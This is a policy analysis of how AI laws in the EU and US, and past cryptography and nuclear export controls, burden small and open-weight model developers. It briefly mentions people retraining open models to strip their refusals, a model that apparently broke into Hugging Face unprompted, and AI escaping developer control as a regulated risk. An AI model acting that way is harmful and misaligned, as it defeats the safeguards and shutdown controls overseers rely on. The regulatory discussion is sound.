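The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. The first starts at roughly 10^23 FLOP of training compute, according to European Commission guidelines. A developer in this tier must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model does not pose systemic risk.

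Open-source developers in the first tier must still provide the copyright policy and the data summary, but not the technical documentation or the information for other companies. They qualify for this exemption only if their license lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines rule out licenses that forbid commercial use or that require large companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama license has the second kind of restriction, so the dispute over whether Llama is really open source bears on whether it qualifies for the exemption.

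The exemption does not apply above 10^25 FLOP. An open-weight developer then has the same duties as Google, whatever its revenue. The Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine is 3% of revenue for a company with €10 billion in revenue but 50% for one with €30 million.

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that has already published the model's weights could comply only in part. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the law, handles a similar problem more sensibly by dropping the duty to guard a model's weights once the developer has published them.

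A start-up that adapts a model takes on its own duties only if it changes the model substantially. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $3 million of computing. Even then, the start-up's duties cover only its changes.

### Revenue tests in the United States

After Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, state legislators moved from liability towards transparency, a less strict approach. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this shift while the later bills were still pending. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a document explaining how a developer looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about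 them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such frameworks.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Amodei is nearly right that it exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that California and New York use revenue only to define a "large frontier developer". In California, a smaller company above the FLOP threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to publish a full safety framework or send the state summaries of risks from its internal use of models.

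These lesser duties are mostly paperwork, and a company that can pay $140 million for a training run can afford them. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets officials stop a release. New York's legislature first voted to ban the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature later replaced the ban with rules close to California's. Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits, which cost more, but an open-weight developer can pass them as easily as a closed one.

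SB 53 is a little unclear about adapted models. Its FLOP count includes the original training run plus any later changes a developer makes to an existing model, so someone could argue that a start-up making a small change to a model already above 10^26 FLOP has trained a frontier model. That reading seems strained, and even if it were correct, the start-up would owe only the basic duties, but a sentence in the law could have removed the doubt.

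The first big federal proposal of 2026 also set a minimum revenue for its lower tier. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A company would have needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer and $500 million to count as a large one, which is easier on a growing company than a single threshold.

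Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework is more lenient toward small firms than any of these. It would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 FLOP and have either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The spending test is a good idea because it covers well-funded laboratories that have sold little. But the framework would exempt a company that built a very dangerous model cheaply. If Amodei is right about the risks, it would be strange to exempt such a model, especially an open-weight one, which would be the hardest to deal with later.

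### Shutdown and modified copies in SB 1047

SB 1047 shows how a few words can decide whether open developers can comply. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping training and stopping the copies and derivatives that the developer controls. A developer that published its weights would have had to switch off only its own servers. Without that definition, a literal reading of the shutdown duty would have ended open-weight releases at this scale. Critics who said the duty alone would ban open models were wrong about the version that reached Newsom.

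They had a better case on modified copies. The bill made a second company responsible for a modified model only if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP on the changes. At the prices above, that much computing costs about $42 million. Otherwise, the original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor other people's versions created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. It couldn't release the model if the risk was unreasonable.

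If Meta had published a covered model and a criminal had spent $200,000 removing its refusals, Meta would have had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent this. A company can take precautions, such as removing dangerous material from the training data and testing how easily retraining restores the dangerous skills. It is hard to say whether a court would have considered those precautions enough. That uncertainty might have been reason enough for a legal department to keep the weights private.

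SB 1047 would have imposed no developer duties on a start-up that spent $200,000 adapting another company's model. Those duties would have fallen on the company that built the original, so the bill would have affected the start-up only if that company did not release its next model for free.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^23 FLOP; stricter above 10^25 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million |
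| Who gets lighter duties | Open-source models below 10^25 | Developers below $500 million in revenue | Nobody above the trigger |
| Main duties | Documents; above 10^25, tests and risk reduction | Safety framework, reports | Reasonable care, audits, shutdown |
| Power to block | Commission can restrict or recall | None | No release at unreasonable risk |
| Modified versions | New duties above a third of original computing | No separate rule | Original developer responsible below 3 × 10^25 |

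### What published weights make impossible

A developer can meet some duties by paying for an audit, a safety framework, a test for biological risks or a lawyer to fill in incident reports. These may be expensive for a small developer, but a government can make them cheaper. Other duties depend on who is running the model.

The clearest example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* adds that companies would have to be able to cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut a model down fully, and would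 have to keep records of the model's activity.

OpenAI can do all of this, but an open-weight developer can do it only for customers who use the model through the developer's own service. The penalty for failing to obey an emergency shutdown order could reach $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with $30 million in yearly revenue would owe a full year's revenue in a day and a half.

If the duty covers only copies that the developer controls, as in SB 1047, a developer can publish a model's weights and still comply. If it covers every copy, the Act bans publishing the weights of any model powerful enough to fall under it. A legislature may reasonably want such a ban, since a kill switch is meant to prevent uncontrollable models. But then it should state the ban in the bill and defend it, so that open developers don't first learn of it when they are penalized.

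Incident reporting is a milder requirement. California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. As Khan said of OpenAI's blueprint, such a duty hardly affects open-weight developers, because they seldom learn of incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June federal draft would count some incidents before they cause harm. That would give closed developers more to report but change very little for open ones.

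A recall is still partly useful because a developer can stop offering a model, warn users and ask hosting websites to remove it. Many law-abiding companies would switch to a safer version, but the people a recall is most meant to stop would ignore it.

### The federal bills of late 2026

*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part of their June draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in House committee.

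The July bill gives officials an emergency power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer can ask for a fast hearing at which the Commerce Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Congress receives a copy of every order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, a limit that might have prevented something like the June letter to Anthropic.

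These protections would help a small developer more than a large one, because a small developer has fewer political contacts in Washington to turn to instead. But the fines could hurt a small developer more. Breaking the emergency rules could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, which is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $50 million. A court might well impose less, but a small developer deciding whether to challenge an order would have to consider the maximum.

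The definition of catastrophic risk in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) has an exclusion that is particularly relevant to open weights. Information from a model doesn't count if people can already get it in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". This puts into law a marginal-risk test that compares a model only with sources other than foundation models. A developer can cite a textbook or a website, but not an earlier open model. A series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, would therefore not escape the definition. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't apply to a model that carries out an attack by itself.

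Trahan released a revised version in November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it adds AI systems that build their own successors to the risks covered, and sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. The July version would have stopped states from adding new duties concerning catastrophic risk.

Two more bills followed within weeks. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared these two with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

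| Bill | Who tests the model | What the developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | To meet government safety standards; Commerce can block |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards; government can block |

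MONITOR is a licensing law, so it comes closest to what Sacks called a DMV for AI, whereas FRONTIER gives the government only the power to block.

Who does the testing could also matter to a small company. Private verification organisations will charge for their work, and a firm training its first frontier model has no long-standing relationship with any of them. Government evaluators might cost the developer less if taxpayers pay their salaries, but hosting a government team would be a far greater burden for a company with 30 employees than for OpenAI.

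A fourth text, from Senate negotiators in September, would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on developers, and overridden state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care generally requires a company to take reasonable steps against harm it could foresee. A developer can foresee that someone will remove the refusals from an open model, so a court would have to decide whether publishing it was still reasonable, a problem SB 1047 also raised.

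Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. It would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after other safety advocates also objected, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). These objections were the reverse of Sacks's complaint. A bill that makes it difficult to block models also protects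 open ones, so this draft is evidence against the view that Anthropic writes laws to get rid of them.

### Would the SAFE AI Act end open-weight releases?

Contrary to one charge against it, the SAFE AI Act would not end open-weight releases in general. None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe prohibits publishing weights. The sponsors present it as a law on frontier models, with what Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and most open models are far from the frontier.

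The rules could shut out the most capable open models, because much depends on standards that the government hasn't written. An open model can pass a test of whether it refuses to help with an attack. But if it must still refuse after someone retrains it, probably no open model with strong hacking skills could pass today. A competent tester would use the second standard for models with published weights, which might block the strongest open models even if no rule mentions openness.

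The bill's liability rules are less clear. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This seems aimed at accidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody had asked the model to carry out. A criminal who tells a downloaded model to attack a hospital intends the result, so the original developer might not be liable under this rule. The rule is harder to apply when a start-up adapts an open model, gives it access to the internet and finds that it has broken into a supplier's network. Either the original training or the start-up's changes could have caused the break-in. Unless the final bill says which company counts as the developer, both will need lawyers, which the start-up is less able to afford.

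SAFE would also let CAISI, the federal testing centre, limit how quickly a company's models improve and require human oversight of the company's research. Like any limit on capability, these measures would restrict the leading developers first.

The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Until then, the government's main tool would be an order to halt a model, which would do little about weights that had already been published. If open models kept trailing closed ones in hacking ability by as much as they have recently, they would probably pass today's best closed models a year before the tests became compulsory.

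### Four developers

Four invented developers show how much the result depends on the details.

The first developer is a university group that trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. This takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and costs about $120,000. The second is a start-up that spends $200,000 on computing, or about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, to adapt Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. The third is an open-weight laboratory with $30 million in revenue and patient investors. It has just trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens for about $53 million. The fourth is an established company with $10 billion in revenue, well over $1 billion in research spending and a closed model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

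| Developer | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Below the first tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up adapting a model | No duties as a new model's provider | Not covered | Not covered |
| Low-revenue open-weight lab | All systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Incumbent | All systemic-risk duties | All duties | Covered |

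The university group could train a much larger model before its legal obligations in the United States changed. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. To supply that model on the European market under a fully open license, the group would need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Those requirements would be a nuisance for three researchers and a doctoral student but shouldn't stop them.

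The start-up used about 2% as much computing as the original model took, far below Europe's one-third threshold. It may have other duties because of what it sells. For example, a program that ranks job applicants falls under separate European rules no matter who trained its model. The frontier rules affect the start-up mainly through its supplier, so an exemption based on its own size wouldn't help if an American law kept Meta from publishing its next model.

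The open-weight laboratory has the most to lose. European law treats it the same way as Google. If the tests and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is a sixth of its revenue, though less than a tenth of what it spent on the training run. Its investors could probably cover this, but money wouldn't get the company out of a recall order. In California, the same company has no obligations until it trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, and then it only has to file the basic reports. Under Anthropic's framework, it would have no obligations even for that model, as long as its revenue and research budget stayed small.

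The stricter federal bills would greatly change the laboratory's position if its model counted as a frontier model. MONITOR would make it wait for approval. SAFE would put government evaluators in its office and let officials refuse the release. The Kill Switch Act could require it to control copies of the model that it can't reach. The laboratory could instead sell access through its own servers, but it would then be a small closed-model company competing directly with the incumbent, without the openness that was the main reason customers chose it.

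The rules cover the incumbent almost everywhere, but following them costs it very little relative to its size, and it can comply with a recall order the same day. An order against its best product could still hurt it, as happened to Anthropic in June.

Judging by these four cases, the rules are hardest on a developer that has little income and publishes the weights of a powerful model. Few developers fit this description, but many start-ups and universities use their models. The laws in force do not overwhelm a ten-person start-up with compliance work, which is the example critics usually give.

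### When training gets cheaper

Ball's objection to fixed thresholds could start to matter within a few years. A training run at Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million now. If the price of computing halves every two years, it would cost $7 million in two years and $3.5 million in four. All of Europe's systemic-risk duties would then apply to companies with a quarter of the budget, and eventually to a well-funded university, even though their models would be no more dangerous than a model of that size is now.

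Better training methods cause the opposite problem. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. If training a model that can break into a company's network takes 10^26 FLOP today, it would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A model with the same ability would therefore fall outside California's law after one year and below Europe's threshold after three.

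A legislature could still cover that model by lowering the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 operations. But this would also cover Meta's 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, which took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train and which hardly anyone considers a catastrophic risk. By then, the same amount of computing would cost about $3 million at the assumed rate. A threshold low enough to cover every dangerous model would also cover many harmless ones, mostly from small developers.

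Distillation makes the compute count even less reliable, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers can reach a given level of ability with less computing of its own.

Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That objection still holds, even though the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

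The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, and it can declare that a model below it poses systemic risk because of what the model can do or how many businesses use it. California's technology department has to recommend updates to the definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. Revenue tests keep a small company exempt as computing gets cheaper, which is what its defenders want, but they don't solve the problem either, because the company stays exempt however dangerous its model becomes.

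## What did export controls on cryptography do to small developers?

Open-source advocates often answer proposals to license AI models by citing the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Americans could write, sell and use encryption of any strength at home, but they needed a license to send strong encryption abroad. This was a serious problem for anyone who gave encryption software away on the internet, because foreigners could download it too.

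### Why encryption counted as a weapon

American intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign messages, and officials feared that good commercial encryption would stop them. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a ruling by the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court, quotes a State Department official who said that foreign forces had used encryption to hide messages on the battlefield and aboard submarines, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could use it too.

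Officials feared a gradual loss of information, not a single disaster. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study that Congress requested, senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read less in the long run whatever the government did, but they wanted to delay the loss. Licensing also gave them a detailed look at new products.

Until the end of 1996, most strong encryption was on the State Department's Munitions List, along with missiles and tanks. The department had no deadline for deciding on an export license and could refuse one for classified reasons, and no court could review the decision. The Commerce Department had a milder list for dual-use technology, under which it had to decide within 120 days and applicants could go before a judge. Developers therefore cared a great deal about which list their program was on.

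### The 40-bit limit

The simplest way to break encryption is to try every key. An n-bit key has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, mass-market programs could move to the milder list automatically if their keys were only 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 computer. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second, so trying every 40-bit key would have taken 15 days and trying every 56-bit key about 2,750 years. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

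Automatic export approval covered only two ciphers, RC2 and RC4. RSA Data Security owned both, so a developer who wanted that approval also had to make a deal with RSA. This was a normal business expense for a software company but awkward for someone giving a program away.

The rules were also stricter for source code, the text that programmers write, than for the compiled version that a computer runs. When officials moved a product to the milder list, they usually moved only the compiled version, because source code is easier to modify. A company that kept its code private could therefore export a program that an open-source project couldn't. Regulators now have a similar worry about published model weights, which people can also modify.

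Export controls hampered Kerberos, a system for checking users' identities on a network, even though the rules weren't meant to restrict identity checks. People usually shared Kerberos as source code over the internet, and most sites that offered it removed all the encryption code to avoid trouble. Officials also claimed control over software that contained no encryption if it was designed to let users add their own.

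### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") that encrypts email. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, and it spread abroad, although Zimmermann had told people not to use or download it outside the United States. By 1993 he was under criminal investigation for possible export violations. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

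The National Research Council tried to reconstruct the government's reasoning. Two copies of a good encryption program abroad would threaten nobody, but 20 million might, because intelligence agencies could then read far fewer messages. The regulations didn't mention the number of users, so officials had only a broad export law to use against a program that was becoming popular. As a result, one man spent about three years under threat of prosecution for free software that somebody else had posted.

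Officials also struggled to apply the export rules to books. The engineer Philip Karn asked whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included working source code. The State Department approved the book but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Cryptographers typically objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book.

The National Research Council was somewhat less critical, pointing out that typing in the code adds a step at which an enemy can make mistakes, and that several such obstacles together may stop some people. But they didn't stop the volunteers in Europe who, in 1997, scanned thousands of pages of legally exported books and rebuilt a newer version of PGP from them.

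### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise in which manufacturers could put a government-designed chip, called Clipper, into telephones. The chip would encrypt calls with an 80-bit key, far stronger than export rules allowed, but two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to recover the key. Investigators with legal authority to tap a phone could obtain both halves and listen.

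Few people wanted to buy phones with the Clipper chip. Its cipher was classified, so outside experts couldn't check it freely, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could also evade government decryption. Each call included a block of data that let investigators identify the right key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected it. The checksum had 65,536 possible values, so a user could try fake blocks until one passed, and then make calls that investigators couldn't decrypt.

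In 1995, the Clinton administration proposed relaxing export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held a copy of the keys. The proposal kept the idea behind the Clipper chip, which was effectively defunct by 1996.

Clipper was voluntary, but making it the only way to use strong encryption would have seriously harmed free software, because a program like PGP couldn't include a secret cipher sealed inside a chip. An AI law that requires developers to be able to switch off every copy has the same defect, because open-source developers can't switch off copies that other people run on their own computers.

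### Bernstein and Junger in court

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short value that is very hard to reverse. He wrote a program called Snuffle to show how easily such a function could become the core of an encryption system. Its source code filled less than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a license to export the code, his academic paper about it, or his instructions in English. It withdrew its claim over the paper only after he sued in 1995.

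District Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the State Department's licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The government then moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, and in August 1997 she ruled against the new rules too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that she suspended her order two weeks later while the government appealed.

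The Ninth Circuit upheld her judgment 2–1 in May 1999, on narrower grounds. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as economists use graphs, so a rule requiring a license before publication needed strict limits. The export rule let officials refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer a case to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants couldn't appeal to a court.

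The judges stressed that they weren't calling all software speech, and they gave no opinion on compiled code. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought most people want encryption code for what it does, not for the ideas in it. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights.

In September 1999 the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, but the government announced new rules before that could happen. Bernstein amended his complaint in January 2002 to challenge the new rules, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 because the government wasn't threatening to enforce them against him. Some accounts wrongly say that the two sides settled after the new rules were announced.

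Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption code on his website. American Journalism Review's *First Amendment Watch* reports that the government would let him print the program in a textbook but required a license to export it in electronic form. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, finding that such code exists to perform a task. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful, because the government had just changed them.

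*Junger* is therefore the firmer precedent, although advocates cite *Bernstein* more often. But it gives code less protection than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The Sixth Circuit said that courts should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In 2001, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

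### Who paid for the controls

Industry groups produced large estimates of lost sales, which the National Research Council collected.

| Estimate by | What it counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance | Revenue at risk in 1993 | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Encryption sales at risk in 2000 | $3–6 billion |
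| Computer Systems Policy Project | Related computer sales at risk in 2000 | $30–60 billion |

These figures are very rough. The National Research Council couldn't determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, and said only that it was at least a few hundred million dollars a year. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a lost sale. A foreign customer who never contacts an American company may have been avoiding the export rules or found the price too high.

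The loss to small developers is even harder to measure, because much of it was software that nobody wrote. Small start-ups lacked the lawyers and experience with the rules that large companies had, and the National Research Council thought they were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products altogether. Even companies that made encryption software only for Americans had to register with the State Department.

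Someone who wanted to post an encryption program online could hardly find out what was legal. In a 1994 letter to a lawyer, the State Department seemed to allow it if only computers in the United States and Canada could reach the file, or if the file sat in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, with a notice that it was for American and Canadian use only. Such advice didn't bind the department, even in the case it was written for.

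The controls hurt large companies too. After more than a year, one was still waiting for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, though officials had described the permission as a formality. According to a software trade group, another company lost a third of its revenue because it couldn't export a product with 56-bit encryption. Some firms would criticise the system only in confidence because they feared officials would treat their next application unfavourably.

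The controls also harmed American users. Netscape sold a version of its web browser with strong encryption in shops but offered one with weak encryption online, where foreigners could get it. Far more Americans used the weak version because it was easier to get.

Foreign competitors grew, though more slowly than critics claimed. By March 1996 a security company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. But a government study found no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption, and some specialised foreign products were poor, such as a British program that accepted a one-character password.

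### How the controls ended

The government relaxed the controls in stages over just more than three years. After the Commerce Department took over the controls at the end of 1996, it let companies export 56-bit encryption for a limited time if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. From January 2000, companies could sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a single technical review.

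The rules for publicly available source code were even looser. Developers could post it without a license or review, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address. Open-source developers, who had faced the strictest rules at the start of the decade, faced lighter ones than commercial vendors by the end. The court cases probably helped, as did years of lobbying by companies that wanted to sell software abroad. Without those companies, Zimmermann and Bernstein might have waited much longer for the rules to change.

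Some of the weak encryption was still in use 15 years after the rules ended. The 1992 conditions had set a limit of 40 bits for ordinary keys and 512 bits for the longer keys that two computers use to set up a secure connection. Many websites continued to support these "export" modes so that old browsers would work.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. Someone who controlled part of the network, such as a café's wifi, could trick a modern browser and a website into using a 512-bit export key. Breaking the key took less than a day and about $100 of rented computing, after which the attacker could read or change the traffic between them. Two months later, other researchers described Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys, and found that about 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. The export rule was meant to expose foreign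 messages, but it also left Americans vulnerable, though there is little public evidence that criminals used either attack.

### What the officials got right

The officials' warnings were modest and mostly correct. Criminals and terrorists do use strong encryption now, and investigators often can't read their messages. The National Research Council also concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption worldwide, since American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales. It added that few Americans used encryption either, so the controls can't fully explain its slow spread. Major foreign powers had their own ciphers, which no American export rule could affect.

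Governments eventually accepted the loss because encryption also protects bank transfers, medical records and private conversations. The danger was real, but the controls did more harm than good.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The encryption controls are a poor example of regulatory capture. They made products sold by Microsoft, Netscape and other large firms worse, and the industry's main trade groups fought the controls. Security agencies wanted them for reasons unrelated to protecting American software companies from competition. Small developers suffered anyway, which shows that a rule can harm them even when no incumbent is using it to block competitors.

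Encryption is also mainly defensive. A bank that encrypts its records is harder to rob, and the main harm to others is that investigators may be unable to read encrypted material. An AI model that finds software flaws can help attackers or defenders, and people still dispute which group gains more.

Intelligence agencies could tolerate a few experts using PGP as long as most people used weak encryption or none, so even imperfect export controls gave them much of what they wanted. Someone planning to make a biological weapon is more like those few experts than like the general public. An AI control that delays ordinary businesses but not a determined attacker would therefore achieve less than the encryption controls did, even though the danger might be much greater.

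A frontier model, however, is far harder to produce or run than Snuffle, which a student could write alone. A frontier training run costs tens of millions of dollars, and the largest open models need a rack of expensive chips to run. A government can therefore write a rule for the most capable models that doesn't affect graduate students, which was practically impossible with encryption.

The comparison between encryption and AI best supports opponents of controls when it comes to foreign alternatives. In 1996 the United States restricted exports of encryption products that foreign companies couldn't yet match, and some still got abroad. Chinese developers now publish models only months behind the best American ones, so an American restriction on open weights would have less effect from the start.

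### Are model weights speech?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which helped represent Bernstein, made the comparison again after the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026. It argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns as restricting encryption did, but accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules. Earlier, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla had led a joint comment warning the government that controls on publishing model weights might violate the First Amendment.

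Several legal scholars reject the comparison. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that control what a machine does. Even an expert can't understand them without running the model or analysing it with other software. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, almost anything would be.

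Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write to train a model, but not the resulting weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that the free-speech case against California's SB 1047 was weak, though its writers disagreed about whether the bill was good.

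Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for most releases, since people usually download weights to use them. It is less clear for researchers who publish a model so others can study how it works. He accepts that weights may have some protection when a restriction keeps people from using a model at all, or when someone publishes them as a protest. No court has settled the question. A developer who relies on *Bernstein* to publish a restricted model would take a considerable risk, but a researcher publishing a paper or readable training code would have a much stronger case.

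The procedural ruling in *Bernstein* may be more useful to small developers than the slogan "code is speech". The Ninth Circuit objected to a license with no clear standard, no firm deadline and no appeal to a court. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI releases could survive a challenge, even if weights are speech, as long as Congress authorises it and it includes safeguards of this kind. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic came without a published standard. The FRONTIER Act would at least give a developer a fast hearing and then review by a judge, which neither Zimmermann nor Bernstein could get from the State Department.

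## What did nuclear, pathogen and aviation controls do to small organisations?

Supporters of AI controls cite different precedents. Altman wants what Axios calls an "IAEA for AI", after the agency that inspects nuclear sites, and Amodei wants something like aircraft certification. People who fear AI-assisted biological weapons often point to the rules on dangerous pathogens. Reactors, pathogens and aircraft can all kill people directly, so few critics want to abolish these controls. But the three sets of controls differed considerably in how they treated small organisations and in how well they worked.

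### The atomic monopoly

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Act gave a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ownership of the material that could fuel a bomb and of the plants that produced it. Information about atomic weapons counted as secret even if a private scientist had worked it out independently. Companies, large or small, could take part only as government contractors. General Electric, for example, ran a plutonium plant but couldn't own a reactor.

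Congress intended the government monopoly under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to keep the bomb in American hands, but the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Spies had helped the Soviet programme by passing on much of what they knew before the Act took effect.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors if they had a license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It also required the AEC to regulate research reactors as lightly as safety and security allowed. About two dozen American universities run small reactors today, and the current regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), generally doesn't charge non-profit universities its usual fees.

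### What a reactor review costs

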